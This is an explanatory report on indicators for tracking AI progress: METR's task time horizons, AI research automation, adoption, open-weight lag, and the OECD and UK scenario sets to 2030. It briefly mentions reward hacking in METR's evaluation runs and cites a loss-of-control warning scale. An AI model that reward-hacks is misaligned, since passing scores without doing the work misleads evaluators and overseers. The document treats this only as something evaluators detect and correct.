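# Early-warning indicators for shifts in AI capability: autonomy, automated AI research and diffusion

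## What early-warning indicators for AI are and what they have to do

An early-warning indicator for artificial intelligence (AI) is a quantity that people measure repeatedly because changes in it give information about where AI is heading. Examples include the length of task that an AI system can finish without help, the share of an AI company's research that AI performs, and the number of firms that use AI every day. Governments need such measurements because they must decide on safety rules, security and support for workers before they know how fast AI will advance. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the evidence dilemma in the second *International AI Safety Report*. They consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will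 slow, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. An indicator is useful if it helps people work out early which of these *trajectories* is under way.

A *model* is the trained program at the core of an AI product, and a *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps with little or no human oversight, for instance by creating files, acting on websites or handing parts of the job to other agents. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. *Training compute* is the amount of calculation used to produce a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its output. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*,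 so its developer can no longer choose who uses it.

### Capability, deployment and social effect

A prediction such as "AI will transform work by 2030" combines several events. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates them into capability, deployment and societal transformation. A capability exists once one system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when that capability is part of widely used products or working routines. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states on a significant scale. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

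The gaps between these events vary widely. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming that AI will have the same gaps as earlier technologies, because software spreads through the cloud almost immediately and a sufficiently capable AI system might help with its own deployment.

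A case from 2026 illustrates the distinction. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced a model named Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public. Its stated reason, as Willison (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, was that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, examined 1,752 of the flaws in open-source code that the model had rated serious, and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious.

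So the capability existed, but deployment in RAND's sense had hardly begun, and a survey of public AI use would have detected nothing. There were already effects, though. Volunteers who maintain open-source software asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they could not keep up. They had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had passed on, though many of the reports were still recent. Access for just fifty organisations was enough to strain the upkeep of widely used software. Capability, deployment and effects need not arrive in order, and a government that watches only one of them can miss the others.

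Different decisions therefore need different measurements. Sarma and colleagues tie security measures to demonstrated capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Labour policy can respond to observed changes in jobs and wages, although they add that governments need years to set up retraining programmes, better unemployment insurance and other responses. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators suit security decisions better than labour policy, because they compare AI with human abilities and don't measure who uses it.

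### Thresholds and time

A *leading indicator* changes before the event of interest, and a *lagging indicator* changes after it. The same quantity can be both: the number of firms using AI lags capability and may lead productivity. In the Mythos case, Anthropic described published security flaws as a lagging indicator of AI's abilities in this field. By convention, researchers withhold the details of a flaw for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so anyone counting published flaws would have noticed the jump in capability weeks or months late. Testing the model directly avoids this delay. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran Mythos Preview through its two simulated cyberattacks and found that it was the first model to complete both.

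A *threshold* is an indicator value, fixed in advance, at which a stated review or action is due. Sarma and colleagues offer two examples: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI performing more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise any plan that assumes slow progress. But they are wary of "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and exhausted benchmarks meant to last for years, and policy changed little each time. People disputed the significance of each event when it happened, and the right response depended on circumstances nobody had foreseen. This objection applies less to a threshold that triggers a review than to one that triggers a ban.

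Thresholds can also be graded. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It distinguishes an indicator, a pattern to watch for, from an *indication*, documented evidence that the pattern is occurring. Its warning levels run from 0 to 5. At level 0, nobody has observed the pattern; at level 1, it appears only in research settings; and at level 5, control has failed and corrective measures do not work.

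A *decision point* is a moment at which an authority must choose whether to act, prepare or wait. It may fall on the day an indicator crosses a threshold, but it may equally come with a budget or a vote on a bill. *Lead time* is the time between an indicator's warning and the event it warns of. *Response lag* is the time between a change in capability and a government measure taking effect, and it includes the time officials need to notice the change, agree on what it means, choose a measure and put it into force. The basic requirement of any warning system is that

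lead time > response lag.

A correct warning that fails this condition is of interest to historians only.

Economists who study banking crises have worked with this requirement for years. In *Improving EWIs for banking crises* (EWIs are early-warning indicators), Drehmann and Juselius (2012) examined 27 economies and 25 crises. They wanted a signal at least one and a half to two years ahead, because banks have a year to comply when a regulator demands larger financial cushions, data arrive late, and officials like to watch a trend before they act on it. The share of income that borrowers spend on servicing debt was extremely accurate in the last four quarters before a crisis but less so further out, so much of its accuracy came too late to use. The gap between credit and its long-term trend, relative to national income, performed well as much as five years ahead. In the published version,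 *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), they argue more generally that an indicator should be judged against the policymaker's decision problem, which includes the timing and stability of the signal.

With AI, the response lag may be the harder side of the inequality to change. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) observe in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that societies already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that these processes may not speed up when AI does. Even reporting can fall behind. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, and its writers had to issue two updates that autumn because capabilities had advanced too quickly for a yearly report.

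### False alarms and missed warnings

A warning system can fail in two ways. In a *false alarm*, the indicator crosses its threshold but the event does not follow. In a *missed warning*, the event happens but the indicator crossed its threshold too late for a response, or not at all. Lowering the threshold reduces missed warnings but adds false alarms, so reducing both requires a better indicator.

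Drehmann and Juselius work out where the threshold should sit. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *H* the share of events that an alarm precedes, and *F* the share of uneventful periods in which an alarm sounds anyway. Acting costs *C*, the event does damage *D*, and acting prevents a fraction *φ* of that damage. The best threshold lies where

d*H*/d*F* = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [*C* / (*φD* − *C*)].

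The left side is the number of extra hits gained from one more unit of false alarms. The right side is the smallest gain a policymaker should accept. Suppose, for illustration, that the event has a 10% chance, acting costs 1, the damage is 20 and acting prevents half of it. The right side is then 9 × 1/9 = 1, so one extra percentage point of false alarms has to bring at least one extra point of hits. If the damage is 200, the right side falls to about 0.09, and the policymaker should tolerate up to about eleven extra points of false alarms for one extra point of hits.

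Drehmann and Juselius admit that policymakers seldom know these costs even for banks. Sarma and colleagues describe open disagreement about them for AI. One camp holds that a missed warning is far worse, since dangerous capabilities could be in use without safeguards, while early preparation builds expertise and testing capacity that are useful anyway. The other says that premature regulation favours large incumbents, obstructs open-source work and discourages research, and that these harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the projects that were never started. Taken far enough, the first argument would justify almost any spending on precaution. The formula may partly resolve the disagreement, because *C* depends on the specific measure rather than on AI as a whole. Hiring evaluators is cheap and merits a low threshold, whereas restricting a whole class of models is expensive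 and needs stronger evidence.

### Autonomy, research automation and diffusion

Most of the useful indicators fall into three families. Indicators of *autonomy* measure how much an AI system can do alone. The best known is the *time horizon*, which is how long a task can be, measured by the time a skilled human needs for it, for a system to complete it at a stated success rate, usually 50%. These figures come from tests, so they can register a new ability before any customer has access to it, but they don't measure whether anyone relies on that ability.

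*AI research automation* is the use of AI to develop AI, from writing code to choosing research questions. This family of indicators bears most directly on whether progress is about to change speed, because AI systems that improve AI could speed up the development of their successors. Sarma and colleagues rank it as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. It also covers a case that worries them, in which capabilities advance quickly inside companies but little reaches the economy, so outsiders see almost nothing until a company deploys them. However, more automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, since a company may automate more of its research just to keep up its present pace.

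*Diffusion* is the spread of AI, both through the economy and to other developers. Adoption figures can show whether a capability has changed how people work, which no laboratory test can do. The *open-weight lag* is the time between a capability first appearing in any model and its appearing in one that anyone can download. It affects how long a restriction like the one on Mythos Preview can remain effective. Anthropic itself expected many companies to develop equally capable models soon.

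### Four tests of a good indicator

A good indicator moves early, meaning early enough to leave lead time after the delays of measurement and publication.

An indicator also has to take different values depending on which trajectory AI is following, and many impressive numbers don't. Sarma and colleagues note that people who think present methods will lead to human-level AI and people who think they will stall both expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so a higher score does little to show which group is right. Success on tasks unlike anything in the training data would be better evidence.

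An indicator should be hard to game. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and AI benchmarks illustrate this. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to the 90% of human experts. Later models scored so close together that the test could barely rank them. Some of the gain may be spurious. When researchers hid an answer option, GPT-4 could supply it 57% of the time, which suggests that the questions may have been in its training data. Companies can also choose which version of a model to submit. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in a public ranking and released a substantially different one.

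Finally, someone outside the company must be able to check the figure. OpenAI paid for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results, and outsiders had no good way to tell whether the score was fair.

These requirements conflict. The earliest signs of a change tend to appear inside AI companies, where outsiders can check least, while national productivity statistics are public but change late. Training compute is easier to observe than most quantities, but Sarma and colleagues call it crude because models trained with the same amount can differ in capability, and a fixed limit encourages developers to stay just below it. It is also unclear how an indicator's measurements relate to the harm a government wants to prevent. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker,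 Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, lists frameworks that connect AI capabilities to their consequences among the work still to do. Chan and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough, but that several together can make up for each other's weaknesses. For example, if AI takes on more high-stakes decisions in a company while reviewers find more defects in its work, the two figures together are more alarming than either alone.

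## Choosing the futures that the indicators must tell apart

To check whether an indicator can distinguish between trajectories, officials have to write down what they would expect it to show under each one before the figures come in. Otherwise, they can easily fit almost any number to the trajectory they already favour. Suppose most firms have barely begun to use existing AI tools, so that adoption would keep rising for years if progress stopped tomorrow, and would also rise if progress accelerated. Even a steep rise in adoption would then be poor evidence for either trajectory.

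The reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 shows why it helps to decide beforehand which measurements would reveal a plateau in AI progress. Many people found the model disappointing, and interest surged in an essay by Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor that treats AI as a "normal technology". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) thought this strange, and asked in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* how reliable people's evidence could be if a single product update changed their view of AI's whole course. The release gave evidence both for and against a plateau. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, note that users in a public ranking did not prefer GPT-5 to the older GPT-4o, yet GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a mathematics competition for high-school students, compared with 42% for GPT-4o.

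The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, first isolates the points of dispute and then names indicators for policymakers to track. In *What If?*, the publisher O'Reilly describes a related practice among scenario planners. They write rival scenarios, look for strategies that would work in any of them, and watch for "news from the future", early events that fit one scenario better than another.

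### Two sets of scenarios to 2030

The OECD published four scenarios for AI in 2030 in February 2026. If progress stalls, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025 and still need detailed instructions and review. If it slows, they are useful assistants on well-defined jobs that would take a person hours or days. If it continues, they complete many month-long professional projects on a computer while people set the direction. If it accelerates, they match or surpass humans on most or all cognitive abilities, though robots still lag. Hobbs and colleagues give each scenario a precedent: passenger aircraft stopped getting faster around 1960, antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, computer chips kept doubling in power for five decades, and the price of DNA sequencing fell at an increasing rate after 2000.

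The team reviewed published research and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics. The OECD's expert group on AI futures then commented on the scenarios. The evidence ends in October 2025. The interviewees mostly expected performance in line with slowed or continued progress, but all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible, and they had little confidence in their predictions. The paper assigns no probabilities, and nine interviewees would be a weak basis for any.

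Hobbs and colleagues made the scenarios concrete by extrapolating the time horizon for software tasks, which had been doubling about every seven months, to mid-2030. If progress stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing, at 4 hours. If progress slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and the horizon reaches 2 days. If progress continues, the horizon keeps doubling every seven months and reaches 24 days. If progress accelerates, each doubling is 10% faster than the one before, and the horizon exceeds a month. These are 24-hour days, so 2 days is 48 hours of human work, more than an ordinary working week, and 24 days is 576 hours, or about 14 weeks of full-time work.

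The 10% matters more than it may seem. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 90% as long, an endless series of doublings takes only

7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months,

so the curve reaches infinity in under six years. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% relatively arbitrary. With 30% the scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3% in 2034.

Early on, however, the curves almost coincide. If each starts with a seven-month doubling time, the horizon grows about 2.9-fold in the first year when progress is slowing, 3.3-fold when it is steady and 3.5-fold when it is accelerating. Ordinary measurement error could hide these differences. After two years the factors are about 6, 11 and 16, and after three years 12, 35 and 116. A government that relies on the time horizon alone may therefore need at least two years of data to tell these trajectories apart.

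The UK's Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, together with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It groups five scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or accelerates. If progress slows, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. Slow Burn then has limited adoption and little disruption, while Open Frontier has much wider adoption and harms that are hard to contain. If progress continues, AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most work and many new jobs appear, whereas in Transformation Economy, AI displaces workers on a large scale and the profits mostly go abroad. Progress accelerates only in Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and developers neglect safety as they race one another.

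The method dates from 2023, when officials and more than 70 experts picked five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes. They kept the 13 coherent combinations out of a possible 32, and the experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. For the new edition, officials rewrote the evidence and separated labour displacement from adoption, which made six uncertainties: capability, model access, security, global cooperation, adoption and labour displacement. The Government Office for Science treats the scenarios' likelihoods as out of scope. Because the experts voted for variety, their choice does not imply that the five scenarios are equally probable.

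The two sets differ on whether capabilities could plateau. The OECD treats a plateau as a real possibility, while the UK's first key finding is that capabilities will continue to increase. Their agreement on everything else is weaker support than it appears, because the sets are not independent. The OECD says its paper contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose lead author, Yoshua Bengio, was one of the nine people interviewed for the OECD paper. Another interviewee worked at the AI Security Institute.

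Some of the numbers are also out of date. The Government Office for Science cites figures from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that put the software time horizon at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026. Twelve hours is already three times the OECD's figure for a stall in 2030. The rise implies a doubling roughly every three months. The OECD would count a return to doubling every seven months as continued progress, but it would now be a marked slowdown. A stall could still happen, but from a higher level. Whoever builds a warning system should define each trajectory as a change from a dated baseline and update the baseline when new data arrive.

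### Three disputes behind the scenarios

Scenarios describe where AI might go without explaining why informed people disagree about it. Sarma and colleagues trace the disagreement to three questions.

One open question is whether present methods suffice for human-level AI. Those who think so, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, point out that models have improved predictably as developers increased computing power and data by several orders of magnitude. They expect this to continue with only incremental changes in design. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argued in 2022 that language models lack an internal model of the world and cannot plan, and he proposed a different architecture. Gary Marcus doubts that deep learning, the family of methods behind all current frontier models, can produce human-level AI at all. Some sceptics add that present systems could not even invent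 their own successors, because that takes conceptual leaps they cannot reliably make. A shortage of data could also limit progress, since one estimate has developers using up the stock of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

Sarma and colleagues would look at training runs costing $10 billion or more and ask whether the gains carry over to unfamiliar problems. Stronger forms of the sceptics' position have become harder to defend. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI*, another scenario set, includes a plateau story in which the models of 2026 still make mistakes on basic reasoning tasks, but in June 2026 the Government Office for Science reported that AI already surpassed experts in certain domains and worked with high autonomy. Hobbs and colleagues raise a narrower doubt. They expect the fastest gains on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics,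 and consider it uncertain how well those gains will transfer to other kinds of reasoning.

Another question is how fast AI spreads once it is capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that very capable systems would learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own deployment. Others expect slower diffusion because of regulation, liability, the reorganisation of firms, the need for robots and factories, and public resistance. Danish data up to early 2024 show almost no effect on the labour market. That fits slow diffusion, but it also fits a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years on new skills and routines before the benefits appear. Sarma and colleagues doubt that current adoption figures can settle the matter, which seems right as long as both sides expect the same figures.

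The remaining dispute is about *take-off*, meaning how quickly capabilities would improve once AI can do the key research tasks, and whether outsiders would notice in time. People define fast and slow take-offs in different ways. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a take-off fast if AI goes from human level to far beyond it within minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines a slow take-off by economic growth, as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Growth at that rate would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards.

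Christiano argued in 2018 that change will be gradual, because AI will speed up research slightly before it speeds it up dramatically, and people will see the effects. Bostrom and others think automated research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a company before it deploys anything. A third camp expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas to leave a decade or more between fully automated research and superintelligence. A model by the researcher Tom Davidson brings the gradual and rapid views closer together. Under many of its assumptions, modest automation accelerates research substantially, but the world has already changed a great deal by the time AI reaches full human level.

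### Normal technology and rapid take-off

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI will be weak. The essay rejects the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) explicitly calls advanced AI transformative, and holds that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than progress in capabilities will. It lists *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same in turn, among the subjects that need evidence.

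In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote published in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement. Even then, Narayanan argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The best-known version of the opposite view comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues described a scenario in which AI automates AI research and capabilities then rise rapidly. The group updated its forecasting model in December 2025. According to Sarma and colleagues, the model forecasts when AI will meet a demanding standard, matching or exceeding the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. They add that one can accept the model's early date without expecting a sudden leap afterwards. Narayanan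 and Kapoor nevertheless think it is hard to find a middle ground between their own view and *AI 2027*.

Others have since made similar forecasts. In February 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two AI would expand the effective workforce of each leading company from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote on 19 November that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continue. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano was by then warning of the same prospect, so someone who expects gradual change can still think it might come soon.

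Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger as saying that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" is already happening. If that means AI helping to build AI, hardly anybody disputes it, but people do disagree about whether the improvements compound.

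### What each trajectory predicts

In the table below, the time horizons and doubling times follow the OECD's extrapolation, and the adoption column draws on both scenario sets. The entries on research automation and open-weight lag are mostly inferences from the scenarios' logic.

| Trajectory | Time horizon (software, 50% success, mid-2030) | AI research automation | Pace of progress | Adoption | Open-weight lag |
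|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 4 hours on the 2025 baseline; flat from whatever level it has reached | Existing tools spread among researchers, who still plan and check the work | Falls to almost nothing | Still rises, as organisations catch up with existing tools | Shrinks towards zero, because the frontier stands still |
| Slowed | 2 days (48 working hours) | AI does more well-defined coding and experiments; people choose the questions | Each doubling takes longer than the last | Limited or considerable | Probably shrinks |
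| Continued | 24 days (576 working hours) | AI carries out month-long projects; people set the direction | Doubling time stays constant | Grows, with people supervising most tasks or few of them | Roughly steady |
| Accelerated | More than a month (over 730 working hours) | AI does most of the research, including the choice of questions | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Usually rapid, but slow if institutions cannot keep up | May lengthen if leading companies withhold their best models |

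Adoption is the worst guide to capability because it can rise in every row. The share of code that AI writes has the same defect, since researchers would keep adopting existing tools even in a stall. The kind of work that AI does is more informative, because only acceleration clearly requires AI to choose the research questions.

The trajectories differ by definition in their pace of progress, but measuring that pace takes several doublings. Time horizons separate them better in some fields than in others. For navigating real websites, the OECD projects horizons of 4 minutes, 1 hour, 14 days and over a month across the four trajectories. For doctoral-level science questions, the projections distinguish only a stall, at one day, from the rest, which all reach a month or more. Self-driving distance does not separate continued from accelerated progress, because both give one day of driving without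 human intervention. These projections rest on less data than the software trend does, but they still support measuring several fields. In one OECD variant of the stall, AI improves at coding and mathematics and at little else, so a software horizon could keep rising and mislead anyone who relied on it.

Open-weight lag needs to be reported with the doubling time of the time horizon. If open models trail by *L* months and the time horizon doubles every *T* months, the best model's horizon is 2^(*L*/*T*) times the best open model's. A six-month lag means a factor of about 1.8 when *T* is seven months and 4 when it is three, so the gap in horizons can widen even if the lag stays constant. The lag also depends on what companies choose to release, so it is weak evidence about the trajectory.

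A government has to keep measuring after it believes it has identified the trajectory, because the trajectory can change. Hobbs and colleagues point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau.

### When capability rises quickly and adoption does not

Suppose that time horizons are doubling every few months while most firms work much as before. Kapoor and colleagues would expect this, because organisations change slowly. People who expect a rapid take-off could expect it too, if AI companies keep their best systems for internal research. More adoption data would therefore not help a government choose between the two views. The choice matters because slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt if the normal-technology view is right, but is no reassurance if the take-off view is right.

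Observing research automation and the pace of progress together, inside the companies, would help tell these futures apart. If bottlenecks dominate, automation rises without speeding up progress. If improvements compound, progress should speed up too, by more than the growth in computing power can explain. A sustained speedup of that kind would be strong evidence of the discontinuity that Narayanan makes an exception for.

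It would not refute the other half of the normal-technology view, that society changes slowly whatever happens in the laboratory. Testing that claim would require measuring how long successive generations of AI take to go from demonstrated ability to routine use. A delay that shrinks as systems become more capable would support Aschenbrenner's argument, while one that stays at several years would support Narayanan and Kapoor's. Outsiders can collect most of this data. Evidence on research is harder to get because the companies own the productivity figures and the records of who or what wrote each change to their code. Sarma and colleagues suggest that companies share this information with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium.

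## Measuring how long a task AI can complete on its own

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon because ordinary benchmarks saturated too quickly to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 (2019) and o1 (2024). Measuring tasks by how long they take humans let the researchers plot both models on the same chart.

The horizon is based on how long a task takes people, not how long the AI spends working. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The horizon also doesn't measure the total amount of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

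### From tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score. The 2025 collection had 170. Of these, 66 were single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 came from HCAST, a set of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. The other seven, from RE-Bench, were machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each. In a typical nine-minute task, the solver fixes a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, the solver makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

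Skilled people then do the tasks while being timed. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

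Next, METR runs the model on every task, currently six times each. A program called a *scaffold* gives the model tools and feeds the results of its actions back to it. Staff check the runs for *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task, and rescore any runs where they find it. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

The results go into a logistic curve, a standard way of relating a probability to another quantity. Let *p*(*t*) be the probability that the AI succeeds on a task that takes a person *t* minutes. The curve is

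ln[*p*(*t*) / (1 − *p*(*t*))] = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

A more capable AI has a higher *α*, while *β* sets how quickly its odds of success fall each time the task doubles in length. When *p* is 50% the left side is zero, so

time horizon = 2^(*α*/*β*).

Suppose an AI succeeds in 77% of its attempts at 16-minute tasks and 23% of its attempts at 256-minute tasks. The left side is ln(0.77/0.23) = 1.21 for the short tasks and −1.21 for the long ones. Since log₂ 16 = 4 and log₂ 256 = 8, the slope *β* is 2.42/4 = 0.605, and *α* is 1.21 + 4 × 0.605 = 3.63. The time horizon is 2^(3.63/0.605) = 2^6 = 64 minutes. The curve passes through both points exactly because there are only two task lengths. For a full set of tasks, METR chooses the values of *α* and *β* that best match all the results, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones.

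Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling appears as a straight line. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, METR does not use release dates when fitting each model's horizon. The exponential growth METR observed is therefore not built into the method.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

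In the worked example, the AI reaches 80% success only on tasks of 13 minutes or less, about a fifth of its 50% horizon. The ratio depends only on the slope:

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(1.386/*β*),

where 1.386 is ln(0.8/0.2). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.6. With so gentle a slope, doubling the length of a task from 64 to 128 minutes lowers the success rate only from 50% to 35%. In the other direction, tasks have to become much shorter before the AI is reliable.

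METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours, suggest why success rates fall gradually as tasks get longer. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate partly reflects a mix of tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks short enough that few are beyond its ability.

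On the same illustrative curve, the 99% horizon would be about 20 seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result. Which success rate matters depends on the use. A company that leaves an AI unsupervised needs high reliability, but someone who can check the output and try again may accept much less. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that for some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate at all would be transformative.

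### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues tested 13 models released since 2019 and found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, possibly faster from 2024. In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of around 50 minutes.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 barely changed, at 196 days. But for models since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, largely because METR had changed the tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

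The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

| METR's estimate | Tasks | Best model's 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | About 50 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | About 7 months since 2019 |
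| January 2026 | 228 | 5 hours 20 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.3 months since 2023; 2.9 months since 2024 |
| November 2026 | New, harder tasks | Up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

Much of the difference between the two reports' headline doubling times, seven months and then 3.6 months, comes from their different starting years. The November figure lies between METR's January figures for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it does not by itself show that doubling became faster during 2026.

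It is easy to check the November figure roughly. From about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is log₂ 27 = 4.75 doublings in 20 months, so

20 / 4.75 = 4.2 months per doubling.

If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 47 hours. The rough check gives 4.2 months instead partly because it uses only two points, dated by METR's reports, while METR fits a line through many models, dated by their release. The points also come from different sets of tasks. And the check is sensitive to error in the last value. If the true horizon were 54 hours, the check would give 3.5 months, and if it were 13.5 hours, 5.3 months. Given that range, the two estimates are compatible, and both are well below seven months.

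### Few human timings, at high cost

All these figures depend on how long people took to complete the tasks, and METR has fewer timings than the chart's precision might suggest. People typically made about four attempts per task. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human timing for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The shortage is worst at the task lengths the newest models can reach. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

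Timing people on long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time, more than all the human attempts in the 2025 paper combined. This could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. Each time the horizon doubles, so does the cost of timing one person on one task of that length.

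*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the weak human timings matter. METR treats each human time as exact and leaves out failed attempts, although people failed nearly half of the HCAST attempts in the 2025 paper. Counting the failures raises the models' horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the timings as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

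The doubling time is more robust than the horizon itself because it depends on ratios. If every human time were twice the true value, every model's horizon would double as well, and the line on the chart would move up without becoming steeper. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length changes the slope. Such an error could arise if, as ErnestScribbler suggests, METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which outsiders cannot test with the published data. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would have underestimated the growth.

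An error in the level shifts the date of an early warning. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by a little over four months. That is tolerable for a plan that looks five years ahead but serious for a measure that takes a year to prepare, because it could use up a third of the notice.

Time-horizon estimates are also statistically noisy. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729. Choices in the analysis add further uncertainty. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR describes a mistake in its curve-fitting. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. METR expects such choices to matter more as models come to succeed at nearly all of its tasks.

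### Tidy tasks, mostly in software

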